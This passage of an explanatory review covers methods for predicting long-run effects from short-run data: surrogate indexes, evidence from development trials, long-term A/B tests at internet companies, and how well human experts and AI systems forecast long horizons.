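A surrogate can also mislead when a hidden factor affects both it and the outcome. A badly damaged heart may produce irregular beats and also make death more likely, so suppressing the beats would leave the damage in place. Determined people may likewise find work sooner and do better ten years later. Suppose that, for this reason, each extra point of early employment is associated with 0.5 points more later employment, but the effect of taking an early job is to reduce later employment by 0.1 points. A programme that raises early employment by 8 points would then lower later employment by 0.8 points, while the index would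 predict a gain of 4. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for cases with such hidden factors.

The paradox can also occur when a policy improves the surrogate mainly for people who don't benefit from the improvement. Suppose half the participants in a job scheme are students. Each month of early work lowers a student's later earnings by $10 a week, because it takes time away from studying, and raises everyone else's by $30. If the amount of early work varied equally within each group in the past, older records will show an average gain of $10 a week per month of work. The scheme adds two months of work for students and none for the others, who would have found jobs anyway. Early work rises by one month on average, so the index predicts a gain of $10 a week. In fact, students lose $20 a week and the others gain nothing, so average earnings fall by $10 a week.

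In 2002, Wang and Taylor proposed three conditions that together rule out the paradox. The treatment must shift the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards. Higher surrogate values must go with better average outcomes. And at any given value of the surrogate, treated people must do at least as well as untreated people. Hsiao and colleagues point out that a treatment can violate such conditions without causing harm. They add that researchers can check the conditions only in an earlier study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and the relationship between the two may differ in the new study.

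Hsiao and colleagues therefore estimate how large that difference would have to be for the treatment to do harm. They generate many altered versions of the relationship between surrogate and outcome in the earlier study. They then apply each version to the surrogate values in the new study and calculate the treatment effect it implies. The paradox is a real possibility if the effect is negative in many versions that differ only slightly from the original, but the result is more trustworthy if the effect becomes negative only in extreme versions. Someone still has to judge how much the relationship might plausibly have changed.

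### A test on nine development trials

GAIN is a single programme, so the index might have worked there by luck. Bernard and colleagues ran a broader test on nine randomised trials in poorer countries, with outcomes measured 5 to 20 years after treatment. The trials included the Ugandan business grants, deworming in Kenya, psychotherapy in Pakistan, and conditional payments to families in Mexico and Colombia. For each trial, they hid the long-run results, predicted them from earlier survey rounds, and compared the predicted effect with the real one. They learned the relationship between early and late outcomes from each trial's own control group, which should have limited comparability problems.

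Ten versions of the method, from simple regressions to machine learning, all underestimated the long-run effect on average, though in several the bias was of borderline statistical significance. The average true effect was 0.105 standard deviations, and the average error ranged from −0.049 to −0.069, so a typical version recovered about half of the benefit. Individual predictions were also unreliable. Even in the best version, the typical error (the root mean squared error) was 0.10, about as large as the average effect.

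The predictions had larger errors for programmes with larger effects. In the version the researchers studied most closely, a programme with a true effect of 0.30 standard deviations would have an average predicted effect of only 0.09. They suggest that the surveys missed some of the ways the programmes worked. For example, a payment to a family might improve a child's confidence as well as school attendance, but a survey that records only attendance would miss part of the benefit.

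Noise in the early measures can also make the predicted effect too small. Suppose that each point of skill adds 0.5 points to a later outcome and a programme raises skill by 8 points, so the true effect is 4. If half the variation in scores on a skills test is random error, a regression will give each test point a weight of only 0.25, and the index will predict an effect of 2. Averaging two such tests with independent errors raises the prediction to 2.7, and averaging ten raises it to 3.6. *Long-term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) finds, in simulations, that using many noisy measures and shrinking their weights works much better than selecting only a few. It also reports favourable results on the GAIN data.

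Bernard and colleagues did not find that the bias was smaller where the early measures predicted the long-run outcome more accurately. A team that naturally chooses the surrogates that best forecast the level of an outcome may therefore still misjudge a programme's effect on it. For example, a child's height at ten may predict adult income well, but a programme that raises income by teaching accounting will not change anyone's height.

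Their evidence was inconclusive on whether the bias grows as the gap between the early measures and the final outcome widens. In GAIN, waiting six quarters instead of two almost doubled the estimate and brought it close to the true value, but waiting longer made little difference. Nobody knows whether most programmes have a similar point after which waiting longer adds little, or how an evaluator could recognise it in advance.

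The index also made estimates more precise, with standard errors averaging 52% of those from the real long-run data. Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index's estimate as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That fits their nine trials, but in other settings the index can overstate the effect. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes how this happens when early success attracts further investment. Suppose a company gives its best early customers extra discounts in later years. In its records, high early spending goes with very high later spending, partly because of those discounts. An index built on these records will overstate the effect of a new treatment that raises early spending but brings no later discounts. The paper proposes estimating the effects of the later investments and removing them from the historical data before building the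 index.

### Changes that stay in place

Job training ends, so its later effects come from whatever it changed in people while it lasted, whereas a redesigned app keeps affecting its users for as long as they use it. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, explain why this continuing effect invalidates the surrogate index. Two users, one with the new design and one with the old, may behave identically during a three-week experiment. If the company makes the change permanent, the first user will still have the new design in week eight, and it may still be affecting that user's behaviour. Knowing which design a user has therefore helps to predict behaviour in week eight even after accounting for the first three weeks, which violates the surrogacy assumption.

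Suppose a new feature brings each user back two extra times a week for as long as they have it. In older records, each extra visit in week three goes with 0.4 extra visits in week eight, because habits fade. The index therefore predicts a gain of 0.8 visits in week eight, but the true gain is 2. In effect, the index estimates how much of the gain would remain in week eight if the company removed the feature after week three. The index can also overestimate the later outcome. If a notification annoys people a little more every week, their early behaviour will not show the later harm.

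Huang and colleagues divide the long run into short periods and use the experiment to estimate how a user's behaviour in the next period depends on their recent behaviour and their current version of the product. They then apply that estimate repeatedly to project behaviour further ahead, keeping the product change in place throughout. They still assume that recent behaviour captures everything important about the past. They also assume that what they learned during the experiment continues to apply afterwards, so they would miss a harm that starts only after the experiment.

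The approach was tested on two experiments at WeChat, a Chinese social network, each with more than a million users. Compared with two simpler methods, it reduced bias by 59.8% on average without increasing the mean squared error. One simpler method assumed the effect would stay constant, and the other projected it forward from past trends.

Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, do without the surrogacy assumption by using whole experiments as their units instead of people. Their method needs a "reservoir" of past experiments that ran long enough to show later effects. It selects those whose early effects followed a similar path to the new experiment's, and uses a regression on them to predict the new experiment's later effect from its early ones. For example, if changes whose effect fell from 4% to 2% in the first 20 days usually had an effect of about 1% by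 day 55, the method will predict about 1% for a new change on the same path. A new change can act through users' early behaviour or directly, as long as similar past changes acted in a similar way.

Watts and colleagues' formula for forecasting fade-out in school programmes uses the same idea without the matching. Online platforms build surrogates from past experiments and from ordinary user records, and Sigerson and colleagues also distinguish between these two sources.

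Hartog and colleagues tried their method on 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, where one of them works. They first checked whether treatment effects changed over time in the same way as the outcomes themselves, as surrogacy and comparability together would imply if the relationships were linear. The paths differed by far more than chance would be likely to produce (p = 0.00002). They then trained the method on between 50 and 140 of the earlier experiments and used data from days 6 to 19 to predict the day-55 effects of the next 50. Its errors were substantially smaller than those of two methods that predict the average outcome in each group and take the difference.

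The data contained only daily averages, so the method could not be compared with the surrogate index, which needs records of individual users. Working with averages saves storage and computing time, but it reduces each experiment to a single observation, so the method needs many past experiments that resemble the new one. Experiments on small design changes would be little help in predicting the effect of a price rise.

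The method also cannot predict beyond the length of the experiments in its reservoir. DoorDash's reservoir shows how effects change between day 20 and day 55. Predicting effects after five years would require dozens of experiments that each ran for five years, and few companies run even one test for longer than a year.

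## What have companies that run thousands of experiments found?

Internet companies seldom need to forecast five years ahead, but even a few months is much longer than most of their tests last. The experts at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop considered the following problem typical. A platform changes the algorithm that ranks posts, and a seven-day A/B test shows how the change affected clicks, comments, shares and return visits. The company wants to know how the change will affect the number of daily users in six months. In the experts' experience, early tests usually show the correct direction of the long-run effect, but their estimates of its size can be far off.

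### How often the direction holds

The experts' view that sign reversals are rare has some published support. In 2012 Microsoft researchers could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. Google researchers reported in 2024 that a short-run effect is usually a reasonable guide to the long-run effect, or at least to its direction.

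But Microsoft's search would have missed many reversals. Suppose a change helps at first and does harm later, and the early and late measurements each have a 30% chance of reaching statistical significance. If those chances are independent, the search will detect only 9% of such reversals, because both measurements must be significant.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined Netflix's tests of the algorithms that choose what each member sees. The tests compared 1,098 new versions with existing ones. A new version qualified for launch if its effect was positive and statistically significant. The researchers made this decision once with a surrogate index built from 14 days of data, and once with the effect measured directly over 63 days. The two decisions agreed about 95% of the time.

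Most arms fail to qualify by either method, which inflates the 95% agreement. Of the arms that would have been launched based on the index, 79% also qualified after two months, and these made up 65% of all the arms that qualified after two months. Together with the 95% agreement, these figures imply roughly the following counts for every 1,000 arms.

| | Qualified after two months | Did not qualify after two months |
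|---|---|---|
| Index says launch | 62 | 17 |
| Index says do not launch | 34 | 887 |

A company that never launched anything would have agreed with the two-month results about 90% of the time, but it would have missed every good change. The index misses about a third of them.

None of the arms that the index would have launched had a significantly negative effect after two months. The counts above imply about 86 such arms in the full sample, and no failures among 86 is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3.4%. A company that launched 1,000 changes a year this way could therefore launch up to about 34 harmful ones, though the real number may be close to zero.

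Zhang and colleagues argue that running more tests would make up for the missed launches. Two-week tests would let Netflix run up to four times as many tests, and they estimate it would need only about 53% more to gain as much as before. This assumes that extra tests require almost no resources and that the extra ideas are as good as the current ones. The second assumption becomes harder to believe as a team needs more ideas.

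The two measurements also overlap, which makes them more likely to agree. Netflix's long-run outcome is a member's average daily activity over all 63 days, including the 14 days that the index uses. If a change raised activity by 2 units a day for two weeks and then lowered it by 0.5 units a day for the next seven weeks, the 63-day average would still rise slightly, so a harmful change could pass both tests.

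Some comparisons cover much longer periods. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier workshop where platform staff and academics discussed tests of feeds ordered mainly by time. Most large platforms instead order posts mainly by predicted engagement, the chance that a user will click, comment or share. In one Facebook test, users with the time-ordered feed spent 3% less time on the platform after 10 days, and the loss was still growing when the test ended. In a 2020 test, the loss averaged 20% over three months. Twitter had kept a group of users on a time-ordered feed since 2016, and a 2022 paper found that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

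All three effects were in the same direction, over periods from ten days to about six years. The results are less useful for judging how the size of an effect changes over time, because the platforms and feeds differed. Twitter's engineers also kept improving the main feed during those years, so the 38% includes the effect of their later work.

### Predicting a metric from itself

When a company uses the short-run effect on a metric to predict the long-run effect on the same metric, Sigerson and colleagues call the short-run effect an autosurrogate. For example, a platform might predict the change in daily users after six months from the change after one week, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. The experts found this simple method hard to beat.

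Netflix's index is a slightly more elaborate version. It predicts each member's 63-day average from the same measure of activity on each of the first 14 days:

predicted average = β₀ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + … + β₁₄Y₁₄

Here Y₁ is the member's activity on day one, and the β terms are weights. Zhang and colleagues learned one set of weights from the same members' behaviour before the test and another from a similar test. Both sets gave nearly the same results.

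An autosurrogate works well partly because it includes every early effect on the metric, whatever the cause. If a new feed makes people visit more often because it loads faster, a count of visits would include the improvement, but an index built from clicks and comments could miss it. Using the index also requires a correct estimate of how clicks relate to later visits, which an autosurrogate doesn't need.

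Treatment effects also tend to be steadier than the outcomes themselves. At DoorDash, Hartog and colleagues found that the difference between the treatment and control groups generally varied much less from day to day than the control group's average. A busy weekend, for example, raises orders in both groups, so it largely cancels out of the difference. Once they knew a test's early effects, the control group's order level added no detectable information about the test's later effect.

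Simple methods are also easier to explain, which matters because managers want to know why a prediction changed. The experts said that people stop trusting a complicated index when nobody can explain it. However, the experts mostly judged autosurrogates by whether they led to the same decisions as the long-run results, and a method can pass that test while underestimating every effect by half.

The conversion factor can be large. The experts reported that when a social network changes its ranking, the effect on daily users may take about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches that size along an exponential curve, the share it has reached after t days is

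1 − 0.5^(t/30)

After seven days, the effect is only about 15% of its six-month size. To predict the six-month effect, the company would have to multiply its one-week result by about 6.6, which would multiply any error by the same amount. If the half-life were really 20 days, the right factor would be about 4.6. The sign would be the same in either case, which helps explain why companies predict an effect's direction better than its size.

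Short experiments cannot usefully measure some metrics. For example, a one-week test cannot measure the share of people who use a platform at least once a month. Most people book travel too rarely for a short test to record many bookings, so travel companies need other signs of interest. Short-run revenue can also mislead, because extra advertisements bring in money immediately but may drive users away later.

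### Advertisements and slow learning

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured this later loss. People who see many poor advertisements gradually learn to ignore ads, which the researchers call ads blindness, while people who see good ones become more willing to click.

Running an ordinary A/B test for longer did not measure this learning well. Extra advertisements have a large immediate effect on clicks, and that effect varies with the season and with other changes to Google's systems. This variation can easily hide the smaller effect of learning. The researchers therefore showed both groups the same advertisements after the test ended. Suppose the group that had seen extra advertisements for three months now clicks on 4.6% of the advertisements, while the other group clicks on 5%. Both groups are looking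 at identical pages, so the gap reflects what people learned during the test.

This method produces no result until the test is over, so Google added another comparison. Each day it showed the new version to a fresh random group of users who normally saw the old one. On that day, these users and the long-term test group saw the same version and differed only in what they had seen before. The daily results formed a learning curve. Across ten changes to the advertising system, users' willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially, at about the same rate for each change.

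Ads blindness can turn an early gain in revenue into a loss. If extra advertisements raise revenue by 6% at first, and users then become 8% less likely to click, revenue ends up at 1.06 × 0.92, or about 97.5% of its original level. Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both the business and users. They worked in Google's search advertising group, so they were assessing their own programme. Their experiments also could not show how advertisers would respond.

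*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer test by the music-streaming service Pandora, which varied the number of advertisements for almost 35 million listeners from June 2014 to April 2016. Pandora assigned nine groups three, four or six advertising breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 advertisements per break. It could not always sell every slot, so the groups heard between 2.7 and 5.0 advertisements an hour.

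In the final month of Pandora's test, the group with the fewest advertisements listened for 1.8% more hours than the control group, and the group with the most listened for 2.9% fewer. These gaps took 12 to 15 months to settle. A 10% increase in advertisements reduced listening by about 0.2% at the start of the test and by 0.7% at the end. Pandora had phased in the new levels over six weeks, but this does not explain why the effect grew, because the estimates use the number of advertisements people actually heard.

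A threefold error in the size of an effect does not always change the decision. With 10% more advertisements an hour and 0.7% less listening, Pandora would still play about 9% more advertisements in total. If advertisers paid the same price for each one, Pandora's advertising revenue would rise under either estimate. The error would matter more if Pandora were weighing a small gain in revenue against the value of keeping its listeners.

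The effects of a single change can also stabilise at different speeds. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports on a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect on listening took more than a year to stabilise, as it had in the earlier experiment, but the effect on paid subscriptions stabilised in less than six months. Stopping at six months would have given a good estimate of the effect on subscriptions but a poor estimate of the effect on listening.

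### Changes that reversed

Most of the published reversals involve the quality of what users see. Facebook removed some of the terms that favour high-quality posts from its ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the largest effects came from removing the terms aimed at clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements.

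YouTube made the opposite change, lowering the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, and saw the opposite pattern. Watch time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a holdout group. YouTube puts the later gain at 0.5% over two and a half months. Both figures come from the company, which published the second while answering critics of its recommendations.

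Facebook also tried sending people only a few, highly relevant notifications. Visits fell at first, but the company ran the experiment for a year, and the loss gradually became a gain, according to extracts from its own account in *Analytics at Meta* (2023). Its data scientists concluded that people who received fewer notifications came back more often on their own.

Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse to see how people would respond (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013, *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*). At first, people worked harder to finish the same task by rewording their searches. They then gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often.

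These reversals, and the slow effects at Google and Pandora, have a common explanation. Total activity is the number of visits multiplied by the activity per visit. A product change can immediately alter what people do during a visit, but how often they return depends on habit and trust, which change slowly. Suppose someone visits a search engine ten times a week and makes two searches per visit, or 20 in all. Worse results raise searches per visit to 2.4, so the total rises to 24 and the change looks successful. If the person later cuts back to eight visits, the total falls to about 19.

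Pandora's data fit this account. Only about 18% of the final loss in listening came from people listening for less time on the days they used the service. The rest came from people listening on fewer days or not at all.

Counting visits instead of clicks would help with cases like Bing's, but not with Facebook's notifications. Notifications prompt visits, so sending more of them raises visits at first. A company would have to count the visits people make without a prompt. In the stock model, these depend on goodwill, which frequent interruptions wear down.

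Sigerson and colleagues cite Airbnb, which found that the short-run and long-run effects of a pricing change can have opposite signs because of differences in how far ahead guests book. Airbnb's tests of pricing algorithms typically last four months.

### The trap in learning from past tests

A company with many finished tests can try to learn which early measures matter by comparing the tests. It plots each test's effect on early clicks against its effect on later visits, then fits a line through the points. The experts preferred this to learning from ordinary user records, because people with more free time both click more now and visit more later, even if clicking has no effect on their visits. Estimates made without random assignment can even have the wrong direction. An experiment at Pandora showed that more advertisements increased paid subscriptions, but when Goli and colleagues estimated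 the effect without using the random assignment, some methods suggested a decrease.

Comparing tests can bring the same problem back. Even with random assignment, one of a test's two groups will by chance have slightly more of the enthusiastic users. That group will have more early clicks and more later visits. The errors in the estimated effects on clicks and visits therefore tend to go in the same direction, which statisticians call correlated measurement error.

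Reshuffling the users in a finished test shows the problem. If analysts randomly reassign those users to two imaginary groups, the true effect on every measure is zero, because the groups were not treated differently. If they do this a thousand times and plot the results, the group with more early clicks will also tend to have more later visits, so the points will slope clearly upward even though nothing had any effect.

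In real tests, the fitted line mixes this false slope with the true one. Let β be the true change in later visits for each extra click that a product change causes. Let V be the variance of the true effects on clicks across tests, N the variance of the luck in the estimated effects on clicks, and C the covariance between that luck and the luck in the estimated effects on later visits. With many tests, the slope of the fitted line approaches

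(βV + C) / (V + N)

Suppose the extra clicks come from clickbait, and each one reduces later visits by 0.1 (β = −0.1). Among ordinary users, however, each extra click is associated with 0.5 more later visits.

| Tests | V | N | C | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled | 0 | 4 | 2 | +0.50 |
| Real | 1 | 4 | 2 | +0.38 |
| Real, with 10 times as many users each | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.07 |
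| Real, with 100 times as many users each | 1 | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| Real, with each test split in half | 1 | 8 | 0 | −0.01 |

The company would conclude from its real tests that clickbait brings people back. Running more tests of the same size would only make it more confident in that wrong answer. Larger tests help because chance affects their results less, but in this example the estimated effect would still have the wrong sign even with ten times as many users per test.

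Splitting each test removes the false slope. The company randomly divides the users in each test into two halves, then estimates the effect on clicks from one half and the effect on later visits from the other. Both halves received the same treatments, so they share the true effects. But an unusual number of enthusiasts in one half doesn't make an unusual number in the other half more likely, so C is zero.

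The slope then has the right sign but is much too close to zero, because each half has fewer users, which makes its estimate of clicks noisier. The company can correct this by comparing the estimates of clicks from both halves. In this example, a difference of 1 between tests in one half predicts a difference of only 1/9 in the other, because the rest is luck. Dividing the slope by 1/9 recovers the true value of −0.1. When the real effects are this small compared with the luck, a company needs many tests to estimate either the slope or the 1/9 well. It also needs at least as many long tests as there are measures in its index. Sigerson and colleagues report that many companies have too few.

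Netflix has also tried judging launch rules by their results instead of estimating how each early measure affects the final outcome. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) evaluates each rule by the total Netflix would have gained if it had launched every past change that passed. A fair comparison applies the rule to one group of users and measures the gains in another, because otherwise the same chance results could make a change pass the rule and inflate its measured gain. Using 123 past tests, the researchers found that a new combination of early measures worked better than the one Netflix had been using. Netflix adopted the new combination and, by the time of the paper, had calculated it for 257 tests.

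A metric that predicted long-term results in past tests can stop predicting them once teams are judged by it. One of Sigerson and colleagues' experts gave the example of a company that finds a strong link between engagement after seven days and engagement after 60 days. A product team then starts sending users a notification every seven days. Seven-day engagement rises, but the original link came from features that people wanted to return to, and the notifications don't make the product more worth returning to. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, and the team may not realise it is gaming the metric. The experts also warned that an index learned from tests of notifications could be very misleading when used to judge changes to ranking.

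### How long is "long" here?

Most of this evidence concerns effects after a few months. Netflix's long-run outcome ends on day 63, and Google's studies usually lasted about three months. But Pandora's listeners took more than a year to adjust, and Facebook needed up to two years to learn that removing quality terms reduced activity. A company that stops every test at two months would have missed both results, and could truthfully report that it had never found a reversal of this kind.

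Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time. The experts think that published accounts exaggerate how often effects reverse, because reversals are interesting. This is plausible, but their own experience comes from tests that someone chose to continue. Teams usually stop tests with very large effects early, so a company has few long records of how large effects develop. If nearly all its long tests began with effects between −1% and +1%, its prediction for a change that begins at +5% is mostly guesswork.

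A company can use a holdout, a group of users who receive none of its changes, to check whether its launches add up to the gain it expected. Suppose a team launches ten changes in a year, each of which raised daily use by 0.5% in its own test. If the effects last and add together, the holdout group should be about 5% less active than everyone else. If the gap is only 3%, the early results overstated the total gain. The effects may have faded, the changes may have duplicated one another, or the team may have launched some changes that tested well by luck. The holdout alone cannot separate these causes.

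A few holdouts last for many years. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes using one at Facebook as a nine-year experiment, a rare long-run comparison between people who see ads and people who don't. It cannot show which of Facebook's thousands of smaller changes were worth making.

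## Can forecasts replace waiting?

A company with no long-running tests to learn from can still ask forecasters what will happen. They can answer within the hour and draw on knowledge that no dataset contains, such as how a similar price rise went at another firm. Specialists have made good predictions of some slow political changes up to 25 years ahead. But people who tried to predict the long-run effects of social programmes did not consistently beat simple benchmarks, and most evidence of AI systems' forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within months.

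### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

In 1988 and again in 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated generalists how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored the answers once the last of them came due in 2022. They used the Brier score:

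(f − x)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

| Subject | Years ahead | Specialists | Generalists | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
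| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The last column shows the score for giving every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases that did change. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so this benchmark is hard to beat. At 25 years, nuclear specialists' error was about half the benchmark's. Border specialists did no better than generalists. Both groups' errors on borders were about a third below the benchmark's at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth below at 25.

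Brier scores tend to get worse with time partly because more countries change over 25 years than over five, which leaves more to get wrong. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues to three published commentaries, avoids this problem by measuring the chance that forecasters gave a country that changed a higher probability than one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5. Nuclear specialists' scores fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

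These results come from few people and very few events. The 1988 round had 13 forecasters, four of them nuclear specialists. The 1997 round had 34, of whom 11 specialised in nuclear weapons and nine in borders. They judged about one country a minute. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. The test behind the nuclear specialists' advantage (p < 0.001) treats up to six answers about the same country as independent, so it overstates the evidence. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance of success.

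The scores also reflect only one of the ways history could have gone. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, while the generalists gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, their forecasts would have scored worse than the generalists'.

Forecasters can also misjudge long horizons through arithmetic alone. If an event has the same chance f of happening in every five-year period, its chance of happening within n periods is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 10% chance over five years becomes 41% over 25. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years gave lower figures for longer periods than the formula implies. Nuclear specialists came closest to it. Averaging many people's forecasts reduced errors, most of all at 25 years.

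In one of the commentaries, Daniel Treisman proposed that expertise helps when causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. To build nuclear weapons, a country needs certain technology and a government that wants them, whereas borders change for many local reasons. He added that long-run forecasts can be easier than short-run ones, and gave the effect of economic development on democracy as an example.

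Etel Solingen suggested that generalists expected any country with hostile neighbours and enough technology to seek the bomb. The data partly fit this. Generalists gave Japan and South Korea a 10% chance over 25 years, twice the specialists' figure, but they gave lower chances to the three countries that did change. Both explanations came after the results, so they need testing on new forecasts.

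Economic trends may be predictable over similar periods. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (himaginary, 2026), a blog post, quotes the conclusion of a study by Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West, who tested six statistical models on 136 long economic series. They found that forecasts could be well calibrated up to 25 years ahead, but not 50. A well-calibrated forecast's 80% ranges contain the result 80% of the time, but they can still be too wide to guide a decision.

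### Why older forecasts teach so little

Scoring forecasts made decades ago would be quicker than waiting to score new ones. Luke Muehlhauser tried this for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* explains why he learned little. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it gave no standard of accuracy. Others are precise but hard to check. A 1980 forecast was that there would be 400 cities with over a million people in 2000, but the available sources had figures only for other years.

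Few of the forecasters gave probabilities, so their accuracy is hard to judge. Being right half the time is what we would expect from someone who claimed 50% confidence, but it would mean that someone who claimed 90% was badly overconfident. Muehlhauser also rarely found a simple benchmark to compare the forecasts with, so he could not tell skilled forecasts from easy ones. And because hardly anyone had planned to check the results, the forecasters had little reason to aim for accuracy.

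Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but it scored each one as a prediction of when something would first happen. In 1978, for example, someone forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. This was close to the true figure of 58.5%, but the study marked the forecast wrong because the share had already reached 55% in 1985.

### Forecasting treatment effects

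A government can know which countries are likely to build nuclear weapons without knowing how to stop them. Paul Poast, the third commentator, argued that policymakers need to know how the risk would change if they acted, for example if the United States eased its sanctions on Iran. Tetlock's forecasters predicted the level of risk rather than this treatment effect.

People can predict the results of experiments to some extent. DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed 100 research projects in *Forecasting Social Science* (2025). Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to the actual effect. Individuals are less reliable when choosing between policies. Otis used seven large experiments in *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds* and found that only 65% of individual experts could identify the better of two policies, compared with the 50%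 expected from guessing.

*Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (2024), by David Rhys Bernard and Philipp Schoenegger, tested whether people could predict the long-run effects of treatments in seven randomised trials. Each trial had results from at least five years after treatment, but only the early results, typically from about two years in, were public. Forecasting a ten-year result from two-year results was therefore like forecasting eight years ahead, except that the answer arrived soon afterwards. Participants already knew about recessions and other public events of those eight years, which may have made the task easier than a true eight-year forecast.

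The 511 participants made 25,980 forecasts of short-run and long-run effects. Academics did better than lay people, and so did experienced forecasters, who had strong records on public forecasting sites. But neither group consistently beat simple benchmarks. Bernard and Schoenegger also gave randomly chosen participants advice on forecasting, details of the programme or information about the local setting, and found no evidence that any of it improved accuracy.

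Bernard describes the errors in more detail in *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a page on Manifund, a site that funds research projects. All three groups were overconfident, so results fell outside their stated ranges too often. Experienced forecasters beat academics on a score based on the whole range of outcomes they considered likely, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how far their best single guesses were from the results. The experienced forecasters were better at judging how wrong they might be, which helps someone decide how much to risk on a programme.

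Bernard recruited fewer than the 30 experienced forecasters he wanted. He had given himself a 75% chance of reaching that number if he got funding, an estimate he called overconfident. The study also covered only seven trials, too few to show which kinds of programme people predict well. For now, a simple rule may serve an official about as well as a panel of experts. Watts and colleagues, for example, advise halving a school programme's initial effect.

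### Where AI forecasters stand

AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. AFP reported in "Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future" (October 2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026. No AI had previously won the contest, which is held on the forecasting site Metaculus. A year earlier, one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. De Neufville (2026), who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that he doubted in 2025 that AI could compete with the best human forecasters, but changed his mind during the 2026 contest.

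Metaculus also compares bots with a team of ten professional forecasters in a series called FutureEval. In summer 2026, the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Chance could easily produce a gap that small (p = 0.935). The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot in summer 2026.

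The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from July 2026. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. However, ForecastBench shows its forecasters the current prediction-market price for some questions. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than those prices and that none demonstrably beat them. A model could therefore do well on these questions by copying the market, but there is usually no market to copy for a question such as the ten-year effect of a new school programme.

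None of these contests measures skill at forecasting years ahead. The autumn Cup runs from 28 August to 1 January (Metaculus, 2026), and a typical FutureEval question from the spring was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A forecaster can answer that well by following the news and recent sales.

Even among people, skill at short-range forecasting does not guarantee skill at long range. Open Philanthropy describes results from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which most questions resolved within six months. Just before questions closed, both ordinary forecasters and superforecasters were almost always on the right side of 50%. About a year before closing, ordinary forecasters did roughly as well as chance, while superforecasters were about as accurate as they were four months before closing. A contest with only short questions would not show which of these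 patterns an AI system follows.

Short-range forecasts can still be enough for people who can change their plans cheaply. A firm that rents its warehouse by the month needs to predict only next month's demand, whereas building one would require it to predict demand for decades. *Prediction* (2020), a theoretical study, finds that short-run predictability can matter much more than long-run predictability when decision-makers can adjust over time, even if adjusting is expensive.

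### When the model has already read the answer

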